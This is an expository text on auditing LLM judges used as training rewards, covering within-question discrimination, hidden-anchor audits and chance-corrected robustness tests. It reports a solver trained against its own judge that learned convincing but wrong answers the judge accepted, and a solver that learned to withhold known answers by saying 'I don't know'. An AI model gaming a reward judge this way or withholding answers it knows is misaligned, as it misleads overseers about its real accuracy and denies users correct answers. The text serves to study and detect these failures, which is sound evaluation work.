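A judge can read the question, ignore the answer, and still pass a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Solvers get 90% of the easy ones right and 10% of the hard ones, so half of all answers are right and a constant verdict scores 50%. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one scores 90%. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%, which gives a discrimination of 0.8. A null policy is guaranteed to have zero discrimination, but this judge is not a null policy because its verdict depends on the question.

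The same thing can happen with topics, if solvers do better in algebra than in geometry, or with sources, if one part of the dataset comes from a stronger solver. Balancing the labels over the whole dataset doesn't remove any of these shortcuts.

Comparing answers to the same question exposes a judge that goes only by the question's difficulty. Within-question discrimination is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, calculated for each question that has both and averaged over those questions. A judge that goes only by difficulty treats all answers to a question alike, so its within-question discrimination is zero.

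This is also the figure that matters when the judge is used to train a solver with GRPO, because a verdict that depends only on the question gives every output in a group the same reward. A judge with an overall discrimination of 0.8 may therefore give the solver no training signal.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how much real judges' verdicts depend on the question. They sampled 32 answers to each factual question from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and had five judges of similar size score the distinct answers. At the judges' default threshold, 72% of the variance in the verdicts was between questions, and the other 28% was between answers to the same question.

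Most of that 72% could arise without any fault in the judge. In the example of easy and hard questions, even a perfect judge accepts 90% of answers to the easy ones and 10% of answers to the hard ones. The variance between questions is then 0.4² = 0.16, which is 64% of the total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When Yue and Vance made the judges stricter, so that they accepted only 35% of the answers, the share between questions rose to 87%. If a judge had the same error rates but its mistakes fell on single answers instead of whole questions, the share would have been 12 points lower. An excess over such a reference shows that a judge's errors cluster by question, while the share alone is weak evidence about the judge.

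That clustering harmed the training runs. The model being trained could answer a question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. A judge's doubt about a whole topic therefore no longer cancelled within a group, because "I don't know" earned more than any rejected answer.

Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of states that no longer exist, but the strict version of one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it could name before, although none of these test questions were in the training set. It refused only 1% of present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so the knowledge was still there.

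To show that the twelve verdicts caused this, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge and changed only the entries for those twelve answers. The model refused 31% of the former capitals it knew when none of the twelve answers were rejected, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all twelve were.

Overall figures would not have revealed the problem. Models trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often after training with random rejections. The judges changed which topics the models were cautious about, but not how cautious they were in general. Adding more judges did not help. A majority vote of five still removed 95% of the former capitals, because the judges doubted the same answers.

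A within-question test can miss such a judge if it uses scores instead of verdicts. The judge gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96% chance of being right. If it gave a wrong city 50%, it would rank the two correctly and pass a test based on ranking. But under the strict threshold, an answer needed more than 98% for acceptance, so the judge would reject both cities and its within-question discrimination would be zero. The test should therefore use the same verdicts as the training. The test also needs wrong answers to compare with right ones. The model named the capital of the Roman Empire correctly in all 32 samples, so a developer would have to supply a wrong answer for that question.

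Yue and Vance suggest a check that needs no labels. The developer takes the answers that the untrained model gives almost every time and counts how many the judge rejects in each category of question. The strict judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with about 40% to 45% overall. But the check works only if the developer picks the right categories. Capital questions as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten categories, because most of them asked about familiar countries.

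### Checking against answers that the judge never sees

Training can make a judge's verdicts less reliable even if the judge stays the same, because the solver changes what it writes. A developer can monitor this by keeping a set of questions with known answers that neither the judge nor the training uses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls this a hidden-anchor audit. During training, it tracks the share of answers the judge accepts, the share that are right, and the judge's discrimination, which is how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

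Zhou applied it to Qwen3-4B, which answered GSM8K problems and judged its own answers without a reference. In each of two rounds, Zhou trained the model to favour answers it had accepted over those it had rejected for the same question. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step thinking to keep its accuracy low, so there were many wrong answers to exploit. The table gives results on the 1,319 test questions. The acceptance and accuracy figures after training are averages over three runs, and the last two rows come from one of those runs.

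| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Discrimination | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The second row shows that the model had not improved a great deal, although the first row alone would suggest that it had. The last row shows that the judge ended up close to a null policy on the answers it now received, accepting over 90% of them whether they were right or wrong.

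The answers had changed more than the judge. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it samples of wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, which were shorter on average, with clean structure and faulty arithmetic. So how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones depends on the particular set of answers as well as on the judge.

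In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then changed by less than one point, which suggests that the judge's reward was the cause.

The size of that gap can mislead when the solver is good. If e is the share of right answers,

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − e) × FPR − e × (1 − TPR).

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − e. At an accuracy of 20% it can reach 80 points, and in Zhou's main experiment it reached 73.5. When the same model could reason step by step, 83.6% of its answers were right before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The gap makes the judge look harmless because there were few wrong answers to accept, whereas the false positive rate and the discrimination show the problem directly.

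A small hidden set is enough to detect a collapse as large as this one. With 128 questions and 21% right answers, the standard error of the discrimination is about 0.06 before training and 0.05 after, so the fall from 0.31 to 0.06 would be more than three times the standard error of the difference. But every run needs its own audit, because results can differ between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs.

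Zhou also tested whether a judge works out the answer independently. An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B was wrong about 7% of the time when it solved these problems without seeing any answer. But when Zhou showed it the trained model's answers and told it to recompute the result before judging, it accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The answers it was shown had evidently influenced its calculations.

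When the judge had to write down its own answer first, with the solver's answer still in view, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. A stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer, prevented the exploitation when used as the training reward, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the solver's accuracy hardly changed, so preventing exploitation does not by itself improve a solver much.

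This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problems and answers that a program can compare. On programming tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge got slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. Writing a solution first helped every larger judge that Zhou tested.

### Correcting robustness for chance

Developers often test judges by adding something that should not matter, such as a fake citation or a note about what the writer likes to eat, and counting how many verdicts stay the same. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets a perfect score on most such tests.

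Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve tests of this general kind on seven language model judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed option without writing any text, which makes it much cheaper to run. All the judges had to choose the better of two answers. In the data, taken from an earlier benchmark, CALM, the better answer always came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have been right every time. Lukassen and colleagues therefore put the better answer second in half of the pairs.

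They also sent each original prompt twice, to see how often a judge changes its verdict for no reason. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that survive the added material, and the consistency rate is the share that survive a plain repetition. Their measure of bias, the excess, is

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate.

Correcting for verdicts that change by chance reverses the comparison between two models, Solar Decide and Kev. With an irrelevant note about food in the prompt, Solar changed 12% of its verdicts and Kev changed 6%. But Solar also changed about 10% when the same prompt was repeated without the note, while Kev changed none. Subtracting these chance changes leaves an effect of about 2% for Solar and 6% for Kev.

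The correction does nothing about a constant judge. "Always first" keeps all its verdicts in both conditions, so its excess is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a judge that reads everything and sensibly ignores the note. Swapping the answers exposes it, as earlier experiments with position showed. So does a change that ought to alter the verdict. In one test, GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the better answer so that its reasoning was nonsense but its conclusion stayed the same. The other answer was now the better one, and a judge that kept its verdict had missed the flaw. For this test, the share of missed flaws beyond chance is

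robustness rate − (1 − consistency rate).

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary judges.

| Judge | Verdicts kept after an irrelevant note | Excess, irrelevant note | Excess, swapped order | Flaws missed beyond chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Always right | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second row shows a weakness of the correction. A coin toss keeps half of its verdicts whatever happens, so its excess is always zero and it appears to miss no flaws beyond chance. Lukassen and colleagues explain why in an appendix. If a cue changes a share q of the verdicts and chance independently changes a share r, some verdicts change twice and return to what they were, so the excess is only q × (1 − 2r). For r = 0.1 it understates the cue's effect by a fifth, and for r = 0.5 it is always zero.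 The excess therefore needs to be reported with the consistency rate and the accuracy, which do reveal a coin toss.

None of the real judges came close to ignoring the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 35% of the flaws beyond chance, the five language models from 2026 missed 2% to 10%, and the typed decision models missed 1% to 12%. But the test is easy. One of the rewritten answers derives the price of a pen from unicorn horns and a dragon's scale, and a judge could notice that and still overlook a wrong sum.

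A cue can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, depending on which answer contains the cue. Most judges in this study marked answers down for a fake citation. The median accuracy of the typed decision models rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A developer who tests only with the citation on the worse answer could mistake a judge that reacts to citations for an accurate one.

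### Which test catches which policy

The next table shows how five policies that read little or none of their input do on the tests. "Prior per topic" means accepting or rejecting according to how often answers on that topic are right. "Longer answer" means choosing the longer of two answers or, for a judge of single answers, accepting those above a certain length. The table lists checks against hidden answers as overall discrimination, which a developer can compute at any point in training.

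| Policy | Answer deleted, question kept | Overall discrimination | Within-question discrimination | Irrelevant change, corrected for chance | Change that should alter the verdict | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Does not apply |
| Always first | Caught | Caught if the order is random | Caught if the order is random | Missed | Caught | Caught |
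| Base rate as a forecast | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Does not apply |
| Prior per topic | Caught | Often missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Does not apply |
| Longer answer | Missed | Caught if length is unrelated to quality | Caught if lengths are matched | Caught only if the change affects length | Caught if the length stays the same | Missed |

For a forecast, discrimination here means giving likely and unlikely cases different probabilities. The longer-answer policy is the hardest to detect because it does respond to the answer, so it passes every test that only checks whether the verdict can change. Two failures from earlier sections need their own tests. A judge that accepts blank pages can do well in every column unless the test set includes blank pages. Testing with different class shares reveals a threshold that suits only the shares in training.

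A hypothetical audit, with made-up numbers, shows how the tests work together. A developer has a judge of mathematical solutions and 100 questions with hidden answers, 50 easy and 50 hard. A solver writes four solutions to each question. Three of the four are right on every easy question and one of the four is right on every hard question, which gives 200 right solutions and 200 wrong ones.

| Questions | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Discrimination |
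|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 135 of 150 | 40 of 50 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 10 of 50 | 15 of 150 | 0.10 |
| All | 145 of 200 | 55 of 200 | 0.45 |

The judge classifies 290 of the 400 solutions correctly, or 72.5%. A constant verdict would score 50%, because the labels are balanced. But the judge's discrimination within questions is only 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.04. Most of its overall discrimination of 0.45 comes from accepting solutions to easy questions and rejecting solutions to hard ones. A policy that did only that would classify 300 solutions correctly, ten more than the judge.

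The developer then replaces every solution with a blank page. The judge accepts 41 of the 50 blanks on easy questions and 6 of the 50 on hard ones, nearly the same rates as for real solutions. This confirms that the judge bases most verdicts on the question, so on easy questions a solver could earn almost as much reward with a blank page as with a real solution.

A robustness test would not have detected this. The judge repeats 96% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again and keeps 95% when an irrelevant note is added, so its excess is 0.01. The developer then takes 100 correct solutions that the judge had accepted and changes one number in each so that the final answer is wrong. The judge still accepts 88 of them. Beyond chance, it misses 0.88 + 0.96 − 1 = 84% of the errors.

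The developer decides not to train a solver with this judge, because its discrimination during GRPO would be 0.10 instead of 0.45. A policy that reads only the question scores 75%. Retraining the judge with the filter of Yang and colleagues, which keeps one right and one wrong solution per question, would lower that score to 50%.
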